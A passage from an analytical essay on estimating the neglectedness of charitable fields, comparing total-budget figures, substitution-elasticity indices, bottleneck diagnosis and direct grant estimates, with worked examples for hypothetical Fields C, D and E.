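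### Estimating what a particular grant would do

The remaining alternative drops neglectedness. Dickens (2016) argues in *Evaluation Frameworks* that the ITN framework is only a proxy for the good that extra resources would do, so people should assess that good directly once they know enough to do so. He also points out that donors mostly choose between specific interventions rather than whole causes. He estimates what an intervention has achieved so far, adjusts for the strength of the evidence, then considers whether new money will achieve more or less than past money did.

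Suppose that one lab in Field C, with 20 researchers, spent $200,000 on two administrators and finished 44 studies the following year instead of 40. If the whole field did the same for $1 million, with the same result, output would rise by 10%. One lab is weak evidence, and it might have improved anyway, so we might halve the estimate to 5%. The other labs probably have less paperwork to hand over, which might lower it to 4%.

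In the units of the earlier tables, this grant returns 0.04, about seven times the return on other money in Field C when σ is 1, and nearly twice the return in Field D. A donor who had read the table of inputs would have given to D, but this grant to C looks better.

The two results are compatible because the table gives the return to *more of the same* spending, while this grant turns money into the input the field lacks. But the comparison with D is a little unfair, because it sets a promising project in one field against an ordinary dollar in the other. The donor should look for good projects in D too before deciding.

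A direct estimate needs no total, weights or σ, and it gives the quantity people wanted. But it needs a track record, which can be hard to find, so 80,000 Hours keeps its scoring system for newer areas. In a reply under Dickens's post, 80,000 Hours adds that organisations change what they do, so a group in a good area is likely to find other good projects nearby, and that a funder who sticks to one area gains useful knowledge of it. Both points apply more strongly to careers, since people can't base 20 years of work on an estimate for one grant.

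Linsefors and Ace propose a middle option, measuring how neglected each *solution* is. For example, large sums go to preventing nuclear war, but very little goes to finding ways of growing food after one. They acknowledge that solutions are harder to list than problems because there are more of them. The counts are also easy to get wrong. They say that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests, but a commenter replies that almost nothing else in climate philanthropy has as much funding as natural solutions of this kind.

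### Where the methods disagree

| Method | Researcher | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Single total | Choose D | Choose D |
| Neglectedness by input, σ = 1 | Choose C | Choose D |
| Index alone, σ = 1 | Choose D | Choose D |
| Index alone, σ = 0.25 | Choose C | Choose C |
| Bottleneck diagnosis | C needs you | C doesn't need more of the same |
| Direct estimate | No estimate | Fund administrators in C |

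Neglectedness by input and the diagnosis both indicate that Field C is short of researchers. This is reassuring because the first relies on amounts and an assumed function, while the second relies on prices and behaviour. If they had disagreed, I would trust the diagnosis, provided its evidence was good, because high pay and unfilled vacancies reflect what the work needs, which the formula has to assume.

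Donors most need to know whether money can buy or save researchers' time, and none of the methods that start from amounts can show this. The diagnosis suggests where to look, and the direct estimate shows roughly how much a particular attempt is worth. They work best in that order, because donors could fund hundreds of things in Field C and nobody has time to estimate them all.

### The case for keeping one simple figure

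All these methods take more work than looking up a budget, and they can go wrong in more ways. Lizka warns that even quick ITN estimates can become "conclusion-laundering", in which people turn their existing opinions into numbers and get the same opinions back looking more rigorous.

Reporting neglectedness by input makes it very easy to choose an assumption that gives the answer you want. Somebody who wants researchers to join Field C can set the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1, and somebody who wants them to join Field D can set it to 2. Both values are within the range of published estimates, and few readers would think to object to either. A single total leaves less room for this, although people can still choose what to count.

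Lizka also warns that errors multiply when a result is the product of many estimates. If four numbers are each typically wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about four, and by as much as 16 if all the errors point the same way. This applies most clearly to direct estimates, which often multiply many guesses together. Errors in the inputs affect the index less. In the Cobb-Douglas case with three equal weights, doubling the estimate of one input raises R by only 26%. But the index needs more guesses. For three inputs, it requires three amounts, two weights (the third follows, because they add up to 1) and σ. Each further input adds an amount and a weight, and nobody has measured the weights for most charitable fields.

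Simple figures are also easier to use and pass on. Rodrik observes that staff at international agencies want clear rules of thumb and don't welcome "it depends", but he doesn't think this is a good reason to give them such rules. In his account, development economists did careful research on particular countries, others reduced it to slogans about free trade or state planning, and governments then applied the slogans where they didn't fit.

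The warnings about complexity are a good reason not to replace every total with an elaborate index. But the total isn't neutral either, because adding up dollars assumes that σ is infinite. The total seems to involve fewer guesses only because its users never have to state this assumption.

### A cheap check

A reasonable compromise is to keep the total, list the inputs beside it, and check whether the ranking would survive a low σ.

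With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the formula for neglectedness by input is short enough for one cell of a spreadsheet:

return to input i = 1 ÷ (xᵢ² × the sum of 1/x over all inputs)

For researchers in Field C, this is 1 ÷ (10² × 0.15), or 0.067. In Field D it is 0.022, which reverses the ranking by totals. A job seeker therefore needs to investigate further. For other money, D's lead grows from 2.2 times to 12 times, so a donor who plans to pay for more of the same can keep the original ranking.

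When the totals are far apart, even the researcher can often rely on them alone. Suppose Field E has only $1 million of each input. The return to each is 0.33, five times the return to researchers in C, so the shortage in C doesn't change the ranking.

The check should leave out anything the work doesn't need. If Field C did policy research and used $100,000 of compute a year, the formula would give compute 99% of the weight, treating it as a severe bottleneck, and would make researchers seem almost useless. But the field would use little compute because it needs little. Where it isn't obvious whether the work needs an input, a quick way to find out is MCC's first test, which is to ask a few labs whether they have tried to get more of it and what they had to pay.
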